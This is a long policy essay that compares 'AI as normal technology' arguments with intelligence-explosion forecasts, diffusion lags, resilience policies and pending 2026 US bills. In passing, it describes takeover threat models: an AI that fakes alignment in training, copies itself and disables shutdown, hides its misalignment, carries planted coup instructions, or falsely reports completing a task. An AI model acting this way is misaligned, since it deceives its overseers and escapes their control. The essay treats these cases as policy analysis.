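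Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect an easy transition. They recall a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are now at real risk. They argue that defenders recovered last time without extraordinary restrictions on the technology. That is reassuring about how things may turn out eventually, but a hospital could suffer a great deal of damage before defenders recover again.

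### How long defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer exists because training the best model becomes more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. Governments may be able to keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but they cannot permanently keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone else. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of soil. She therefore wants to forecast dangerous abilities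 earlier and delay their spread for a limited time, so that defenders have longer to adapt.

Project Glasswing was an attempt to create such a buffer. The buffer was short because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary users did not get all of its abilities. But developers of open models may soon match those abilities without such safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

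The buffer protects people only if defenders recognise a dangerous ability early enough. The AI Security Institute expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. The companies also have to keep attackers from stealing the most advanced models, and a workable defence has to exist.

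Defenders must then finish before the ability spreads. Suppose that widely available models lag the best ones by six months and that hospitals need a year to replace vulnerable systems. The hospitals are exposed for six months. If AI progress doubles in speed and other developers stay the same number of model generations behind, the lag shrinks to three months and the exposure grows to nine. Slow institutions and fast AI progress together make the problem worse, even without an intelligence explosion. If only the leading companies speed up, the lag could instead grow, but so would their advantage over everyone else.

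Toner recognises that very fast progress could overwhelm this strategy, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also says the strategy does not address AI takeover. The buffer does not protect anyone from the people who have the best models first. A government that obtained an exceptional hacking system before its rivals could use it throughout the period when others were supposed to be preparing.

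## Which research questions depend on fast diffusion

Slow diffusion does not protect a hospital from a hacking group with a new AI model, and may even leave the hospital more exposed. So slow diffusion by itself can show that research on a sudden danger is misdirected only if that danger requires many people to use AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say their economic argument, which concerns barriers to diffusion, overlaps little with their safety argument, which is mainly that people can control AI without aligning it. A reader can accept one argument and reject the other.

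### What each danger requires

The grand challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* differ in how widely people must use AI before the harm occurs. The table sorts nine of them by the minimum AI use each requires, based on MacAskill and Moorhouse's descriptions. Nobody can sort the tenth, unknown unknowns.

| Challenge | Least it requires | Parts that need wide deployment |
|---|---|---|
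| AI takeover | Capability inside a company | People gradually handing institutions over to AI |
| Highly destructive technologies | A few users with a laboratory or factory | Nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's |
| Concentration of power | A few users, once an army relies on AI | Replacing soldiers and officials; wealth flowing to the owners of capital |
| Value lock-in | One government using AI throughout its own country | Surveillance of a whole population |
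| AI agents and digital minds | Capability inside a company, if its systems can suffer | Liability for what agents do |
| Space governance | One country or company with its own rockets and robots | The industrial growth that would pay for expansion |
| New competitive pressures | A few rival companies or governments | Loss of human influence as AI takes over more functions |
| Epistemic disruption | A few users with a large audience | AI fact-checking that the public trusts |
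| Abundance | Wide deployment | All of it |

Only abundance depends entirely on wide deployment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede the critics' point on this question. Technological progress has raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the past century, or roughly 2.7-fold. They expect a century of technological progress in under a decade, but they write in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that they do not claim incomes would even double in that time, because the gains might take time to spread.

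The question of AI takeover depends least on fast diffusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a system that pretends to be aligned during training, then copies itself and disables the means of shutting it down, none of which requires any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important.

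That safeguard should catch a system that misunderstands its instructions, but it is weaker against one that behaves well in tests so that people will trust it later. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, which developers can tackle partly by examining a system's internal workings. They also expect ordinary security measures to limit the damage. The AI Futures Project answers that these measures are suited to stopping ordinary criminals, whereas a superintelligent opponent would be more like a foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about their own staff's loyalty. Agreement about diffusion would not settle this dispute.

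Research on concentration of power depends only partly on fast diffusion. A military coup by AI requires an army that already depends on AI, and that dependence may take many years to develop. After that, one insider who had planted hidden instructions in the army's systems might be enough to bring about a coup. Slow procurement postpones the danger, but the best time to study how to prevent hidden instructions is before the army buys the systems.

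With digital minds, too, some questions arise before AI is widely adopted and others arise later. If some AI systems are conscious, a company could create millions of them in its own data centre without selling access to any. Whether they suffer does not depend on how many businesses have adopted AI. Liability for AI agents, however, becomes pressing only as people put agents to work. More generally, *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but says that this is a fact about institutions and that a slow transition can still be unlike any earlier one.

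The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that expanded into space first could outgrow all the others without attacking them. This expansion would require few users and no adoption by other countries, but it would require robots and factories on an enormous scale. The weak links that slow down physical production on Earth would slow these down too.

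Two governments could cut corners on safety in a race to superintelligence while most of their citizens ignored AI. AI-generated propaganda can also reach people who don't use AI, through ordinary social media. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but a chatbot can provide this defence only to people who talk to it. As with software patches, slow adoption may delay the protection more than the threat.

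Slow diffusion gives researchers more time to work on mass surveillance, liability and the gradual loss of human influence, which may make that work less urgent but doesn't make it misdirected. To object to research on AI takeover, engineered pathogens, races between governments and the suffering of digital minds, a critic needs a different argument, such as evidence that people can control AI systems or that the difficulty of laboratory work will stop an attacker.

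### Whether early planning misses its target

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that applies regardless of the number of users. It rests on their comparison of such planning to predicting electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

1. Before anything like superintelligence, there will be a long period in which AI is far more advanced than now but people remain in control.
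2. The problems that come afterwards will depend on technologies and institutions that develop during that period.
3. Nobody can describe those technologies and institutions yet.
4. So plans made now would address the wrong problems, and people living in that period will be able to make better ones.

Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, takes them to mean that any preparation today "will turn out to have been mistargeted". He adds that they argue only against overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not against laws on the harms of present AI. On his reading, they object to legislating too early. That objection does not by itself imply that researchers should avoid the subject.

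Some evidence supports the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but say that his predictions about society were mostly wrong, even about the direction of change, as he has conceded. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, and many people expected AI to manipulate elections on a scale that had not occurred by September 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's challenges.

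The first premise is much weaker because it assumes, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, that there will be no fast takeoff. If AI research started to speed itself up within a few years, there would be no long intermediate period in which to make better plans. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution cannot persuade anyone who doubts the premise. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

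Some early thinking also requires very little prediction. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if a country gave digital minds one vote per copy, it would give the most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. We can see this flaw without knowing how such systems will work. Most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines, so someone in 1800 could have studied factory conditions or the government of fast-growing cities without foreseeing electricity. The argument that early work is futile is strongest against detailed plans for particular technologies, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly recommend measures that would help in many futures.

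Their main reply is that some decisions cannot wait. Besides treaties and terms of office, they give the example of machine-learning researchers, who could refuse as a group to work for companies that crossed certain lines. Companies need these researchers now, but the group would lose most of its influence once AI could do its work. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026, so researchers may already be losing that influence.

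However, a wrong early decision can also last a long time. The space agreement that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite lasted nearly 60 years, which is a reason to influence the next one but also to fear getting it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can freeze categories too early. Measures that only postpone a choice avoid much of this risk. For example, a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System would not require deciding who should eventually own other stars.

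### Speculative and distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true danger may be zero and more evidence could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's course, which further measurements resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where a forecast mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation would not help much.

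The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction does not hold, because forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Facts known only inside a government, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also change those estimates sharply. There is also no precise model of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor want to put first, such as a loss of social trust.

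Members of the AI Futures Project also object to treating an uncertain danger as if it were absent. In March 2020 Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated from the new coronavirus's rapid spread, from "base-raters", who trusted the historical record, in which most alarms prove false. Cowen leaned towards the growthers, who were right. One case cannot show that growthers are usually right, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that some scares were unfounded, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It asks only that people act on their best estimate instead of waiting for certainty.

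This warning is fair, but it doesn't quite address Narayanan and Kapoor's position. The AI Futures Project notes that they never explicitly recommend ignoring speculative risks. Their definition even gives a reason to study such risks, just as the 2% estimate gave astronomers a reason to keep measuring the asteroid. Research on a danger is worth more if evidence could show whether the danger is real than if it will stay uncertain whatever anyone finds.

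Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates for distant risks. The AI Futures Project guesses from their comparison of industrialisation with electricity that they may have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. It argues that preparation would be worthwhile even then, because people now wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and prescribed fewer antibiotics. These examples show that a delay of decades is no reason to do nothing, but they involve problems whose causes people already understood, so they offer less guidance on a problem whose form is still unknown.

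### How likely a fast world has to be

Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely might still support research on it because the stakes are so high. Suppose that a funder can pay for one of two projects. Research on a fast takeoff is worth 20 if a fast takeoff happens and nothing otherwise. Research on slow diffusion is worth 1 if AI spreads slowly and nothing otherwise. These numbers are invented. If p is the probability of the fast world, the first project is the better choice when

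20p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. Now suppose that governments act on the fast-takeoff research, and that their policies do harm of 4 if AI turns out to spread slowly. The condition becomes

20p − 4(1 − p) > 1 × (1 − p)

and the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%. Other values give very different thresholds.

| Value of the research in a fast world | Threshold with no harm | Threshold with harm of 4 in a slow world |
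|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% |

The argument from futility also matters here, because high stakes do not by themselves justify research that is unlikely to be useful. If early research has only a one in four chance of addressing the right problem, its value in a fast world falls from 20 to 5, and the threshold rises from 5% to 17%.

Policies such as licensing AI models or banning open ones can do harm. Studying whether licensing would work restricts nobody, and the study might conclude that it wouldn't. So a government that saw a 5% chance of a sudden intelligence explosion could reasonably fund the research but refuse to adopt the policies until the chance was much higher.

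The separation is not perfect, because officials tend to choose from the options that researchers have prepared. If the study has a 10% chance of leading to the harmful policies, and doesn't make them any more useful in a fast world, the expected harm is 0.4 instead of 4 and the threshold for the research is about 6.5%. For a critic who thought the policies were almost certain to follow, the threshold would be back near 20%.

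Many informed estimates fall in the range where this matters. For example, Ege Erdil's 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 is well above the threshold for harmless research, but right at the threshold that applies if the harmful policies always follow. Low estimates also deserve some caution. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. One surprise about mathematics is weak evidence about takeoff, but it shows how hard it is to be sure that a probability is below 5%.

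Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations for AI catastrophe. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. The values assigned to outcomes are just as doubtful. Some people treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, which would outweigh everything else in the calculation, and nobody knows how to measure the harm of restricting freedom in ways that many citizens reasonably think unjustified.

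The critics prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions proved wrong, and that people with different values could accept. Most research on an intelligence explosion would pass this test, since it coerces no one and costs little if the explosion never comes. A ban on open models would fail it. The critics' test and the calculation therefore lead to similar conclusions about research, but to different ones about what a government should do once it thinks the danger fairly likely.

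### Questions about how AI spreads

Research centred on diffusion would start from what people and organisations do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that very little is known about how criminals and other attackers use it in practice. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm from news reports, so it contains only what journalists noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require better reporting, and researchers to track whether attackers or defenders are gaining in each field instead of measuring only how dangerous a model could be.

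Much of this work would study how defenders adopt AI. A researcher might ask why a school district has not used AI to test its own network, and whether the obstacle is money, staff or fear of an outage. Researchers cannot answer these questions by testing how well AI models carry out attacks. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that many of the institutions most at risk lack the capacity to test their own networks with AI.

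If a patient is injured after a doctor follows a chatbot's bad advice, a court may be unable to tell whether the doctor or the chatbot caused the injury. A strict liability rule might discourage useful products, but clear rules can speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite small drones, whose commercial use in the United States grew quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set out requirements in 2016.

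The agenda would cover working conditions and bargaining power as well as the number of jobs. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh factory work and crowded cities long before most workers shared its gains. Weak bargaining power already affects journalism, where publishers negotiate separately with much larger AI companies over the use of their articles and often accept poor terms. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that regulators could supervise compulsory negotiations.

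Studying how people use AI can also change how we interpret an adoption figure. The AI Futures Project's figure of 76% for doctors who use ChatGPT suggests heavy reliance on AI. But in an American Medical Association survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, most doctors used AI for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Surveys with different questions and samples can easily disagree, and a hospital regulator could not work out which risk to worry about from the number of users alone.

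The two sides dispute how much of this research already exists. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for questions about use. The AI Futures Project calls this false, saying that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the AI Futures Project roughly estimated that 125 researchers worked on catastrophic risk across all companies. Both sides may be right, because they are counting different things. Papers on bias in models don't study misalignment, but they usually don't study how hospitals or criminals use AI either.

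MacAskill and Moorhouse's list includes little about many of these problems. It covers extreme inequality and AI persuasion, but not the working conditions of people whose jobs AI changes or the finances of newspapers. It also includes little about how a school or a small business would protect itself. Most of these problems would arise even if an intelligence explosion never happened, and some would make an explosion more dangerous.

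A research programme devoted to diffusion would also have gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their 2025 essay because much of it is secret and they think it needs separate analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that armed forces are central to any arms race and now depend on AI from civilian companies. Studies of ordinary workplaces would also miss what AI companies do with unreleased models. Ohm, who is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks they pay too little attention to the power AI gives a few investors and companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about concentrated power, but focus more on coups and automated armies than on market share.

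Slow adoption by governments is a topic for both research programmes. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that American and British officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. They fear that these officials would be badly advised during an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that people will turn to private chatbots for help with taxes and welfare if governments offer nothing better. But they also warn against haste, and cite a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. A study of which procurement rules prevent such mistakes, and which only cause delay, would be useful whether AI changes the world quickly or over decades.

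## What each side would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do harm where people use it, so they want governments to strengthen hospitals, power grids, newspapers and other places where the harm would occur. People who expect an intelligence explosion want governments to act earlier, inside the companies that build the systems.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Part IV of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares two kinds of policy. Nonproliferation limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Resilience limits harm and speeds recovery no matter who has the technology. They want resilience to be the main defence against catastrophe.

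They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Officials can pay for research and tell researchers what kind of evidence would change a decision. They can also ask whether any given policy would teach people more about AI's risks. The answer is mixed for open models, because outside researchers can study them more easily, but a company can monitor misuse better when a model runs only on its own servers.

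The resilience measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay fall into four groups:

- **Society in general:** protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Capacity:** technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and international cooperation.
- **Specific defences:** early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI.
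- **Wide access:** open models, competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that wide access could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend widening access cautiously and being ready to change course. They expect everything else on the list to help however AI develops.

They object to nonproliferation for two main reasons. One is that governments could not enforce it for long, because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. The other, also in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If a few approved models served everyone, a flaw in one of them would expose every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s. One stolen copy of a restricted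 model could also undo the policy.

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people before anyone has shown that harm will occur, burdens people other than those who do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the case for it must be. They regard American export controls on chips as fairly modest.

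Their examples come from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. Congress passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These cases are good evidence that officials overreact to new technology, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, since encryption software could not improve itself.

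### Whether resilience would come in time

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, companies and local institutions to work together, which the American federal government is bad at. Restricting a handful of AI companies is much easier because a president can do it alone.

This explanation also supports the main objection to their programme, which is that resilience has to spread through the same slow institutions as AI. If it takes five years to secure a country's hospitals and water systems, that may be fast enough when AI gets better at hacking gradually, but it is far too slow if AI goes from expert to superhuman in one year. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, and to produce systems that could do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI cannot do.

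Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave a further reason in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Resilience depends on noticing and repairing failures. A capable system with the wrong goals might understand that it was misaligned and hide this until nobody could correct it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions gain a few months at most, so society will need the defences anyway. This is a strong argument about hackers, who will soon have models as good as today's best. It applies less to a danger that begins inside a leading company, because there a government could regulate how the company does its research rather than who may have the results. But such rules would also need to cover the company's foreign competitors, or those competitors would catch up and continue the research.

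That is why the AI Futures Project's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, centres on a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo describes four principles:

1. Buy time, so that AI research makes steady progress each year without an explosion.
2. Make companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models.
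3. Spread AI widely and let other companies and countries catch up.
4. Keep the arrangement reversible. If the deal collapsed after several years, both sides would have many more chips than before and could race even faster, so they would destroy the data centres built in the meantime.

Inspectors could check compliance because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare. The necessary hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The plan puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

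Plan A overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's programme more than one might expect. Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, and he dislikes a wide gap between the AI that companies have and the AI that the public can use. Both camps fear concentrated power, though Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about governments that control AI centrally and Kokotajlo about companies that race in secret. But Plan A would require the drastic state powers that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against. If the agreement were the world's main protection, it would also be a single point of failure, a possibility that Plan A allows for by including a plan to destroy data centres.

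### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop at which people from both camps tried to find a strong disagreement about the next few years, and were surprised when they could not. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who attended, then drafted a statement of what they agreed on. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor, and Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

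Much of it depends on what "strong AGI" means. The writers use the term for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. That includes learning new work, acting independently and coordinating with others.

| The writers agree that | They still differ over |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | |
| 2. Strong AGI built and deployed within ten years would not be | Whether this is likely |
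| 3. AI will soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at mundane tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not have arrived | How long such failures will last |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger will soon follow |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
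| 7. Today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether later systems might earn that trust |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting help | |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | |
| 10. Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion at all |

The last point matters most to the objection to the fast-takeoff agenda. Narayanan and Kapoor signed a statement that rapid gains in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for them, although both expect a lack of real-world data to limit such gains. All the writers want companies to report quickly on capability trends, safety incidents and the methods they use to control their models. A critic who accepts this cannot also hold that slow diffusion makes it pointless to study what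 happens inside AI companies. The public still sees only part of what happens there, since Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind METR's finding of faster progress.

The two sides still disagree about what strong AGI is and where anyone could build it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a joint property of a system and its environment, so laboratory work could not produce it without practice in real use. The *AI 2027* team thinks a company could build strong AGI mostly on its own computers, after AI had automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within ten years. If it arrives much more gradually, they think their framework could still be useful along the way.

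### How the forecasts have fared

The joint essay said that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might beat the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the launch reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. At the end of 2026 this looks sound and perhaps a little cautious, because AI has already largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. Earlier in the year, Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that people's remaining mental advantages over machines tended to disappear almost as quickly as anyone could identify them, yet the world was much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected that too, because they doubt that a top score makes a job easy to automate.

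Another forecast has done badly. It was that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. Less than a year after that forecast, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Patel, in a passage Smith quotes, says this took 88 hours, and Williams notes that a computer checked the proof.

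The forecast did not exclude mathematics, so if a proof counts as new science, the forecast failed more than two years before the date it covered. The result is little evidence of whether AI can run a laboratory or choose a good question, because it is in mathematics and people had posed the problem long before. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which Williams thinks may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century, is a poor test of independence because a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

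Both camps made this forecast, although the *AI 2027* team had agreed "only barely" with the predictions for 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. The proof is compatible with the normal technology view, which allows for rapid invention, but it makes it riskier to rely on either camp's judgement of how long AI will lack a particular ability.

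The other predictions for 2029 are still open. None of the writers would be surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They meant that it might usually succeed but sometimes fail in ways no travel agent would, such as reporting that it had booked the flight when it had not.

### How positions moved in 2026

In June 2026, Scott Alexander, another writer of *AI 2027*, gave separate forecasts for capability and diffusion in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a lower bar than strong AGI.

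| Forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Time from AGI until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No estimate |
| Time from AGI until AI clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

With these numbers, people can check the decoupling reply. In most of the futures Alexander imagines, superhuman AI exists before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading. He based the ten-year figure on personal computers, which took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs they were useful for, and on the fact that AI has so far spread faster. AI could also do some of the work of its own adoption, such as the work of an IT department. He now calls regulation a very strong reason to expect delay. A year earlier, in the AI Futures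 Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, he had put more weight on how boldly people were already using AI.

Narayanan still expects no explosion, but he moved towards the other camp on policy. In September he wrote that fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people involved, is a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or levels of harm. He thinks people will remain a bottleneck in research and that this is good, because each point where a person has to step in is a chance for oversight. A closed loop would remove those points. OpenAI had just taken a similar position, writing that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely.

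This is a change of emphasis. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor advised policymakers in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to concentrate on deployment and worry less about how fast capabilities improve. But a rule against closed loops would apply to research done before any deployment.

His argument against thresholds based on computing power is easy to support. If AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, roughly the rate Tadepalli used, then after two years a developer can get the same ability with less than a sixth of the computing power. A fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. But a rule about closed loops would require regulators to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, a difficulty Jackson takes up in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code under human supervision. A regulator would have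 to decide how much supervision is enough, and whether an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day counts as supervising them.

In two November essays, Williams and Smith discuss how much the remaining disagreement matters. If Williams is right that the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, sceptics should still plan for the same kind of world, but with more time to do it. People in San Francisco argue over whether an explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it, and Smith doubts that this is the right discussion. Since he expects extraordinarily powerful AI by 2040 either way, a policy that only prevented an explosion would leave most of his worries in place. It would still affect how long governments had to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor's programme depends most on that.

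Other proposals try not to rely on either forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes two of them in his newsletter. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI recommend "radical optionality", in which governments build the tools now that they might need in a crisis (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 456*). The research organisation RAND proposes a similar strategy for the United States, which includes emergency plans, ways to track computing power and technology for verifying agreements (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*).

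The think tank IFP would make restrictions conditional. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would then face incentives to move staff and chips into other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would suit people on both sides because it would slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI inside the company while speeding up the spread of AI outside it.

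### Three bills in Congress

American politics also moved quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says a remarkable shift in the policy debate began when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and was clearest among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that they had not yet seen federal action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. By December the White House had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

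Congress has three serious bills on such models, none of which is law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three House members, one of them a Republican. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

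| Provision | Bill | Does the case for it depend on a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast capabilities, or the resources behind them, may grow | SAFE AI | Almost entirely |
| Minimum human oversight of AI research | SAFE AI | Largely |
| Government tests before a company uses a model internally | SAFE AI | Partly |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | No; misuse is enough |
| Evaluations by independent organisations | FRONTIER and MONITOR | No |
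| Liability when a model harms third parties through unintended actions | SAFE AI | No |

Someone certain that a fast takeoff was impossible would have little reason to limit the growth of AI capabilities. Limits would give hospitals longer to improve their security, but they would also delay useful products, and a government could help the hospitals more cheaply by paying for the security. But if capabilities might increase suddenly, a limit could be the only measure that gave anyone time to react.

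The oversight requirement appeals to a wider group. It would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what Narayanan proposed in September. He doesn't expect an intelligence explosion, but he thinks a closed loop could make people lose control over AI. People can support a rule against closed loops for that reason without predicting when the loss of control would happen.

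Tests before internal use make sense if a model can do serious harm without being released to the public. An intelligence explosion is one way this could happen, but the risk that an agent breaks into other computers during an experiment is also a reason to test. Approval before release addresses misuse. It is the kind of licensing that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose, although the article describes it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

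Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a more specific limit on the loop. He wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. A waiting period would slow an explosion much more than it would slow ordinary progress. Suppose a company needs 120 days to produce a new generation of models and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. A 90-day wait would make each generation take 75% longer. If automation cut the 120 days to 30, the same wait would make each generation take four times as long. A company could still use its older models during the wait, however.

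Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of that year. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as about three years at the old pace. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, so it might be the only part of the law in force during a fast takeoff.
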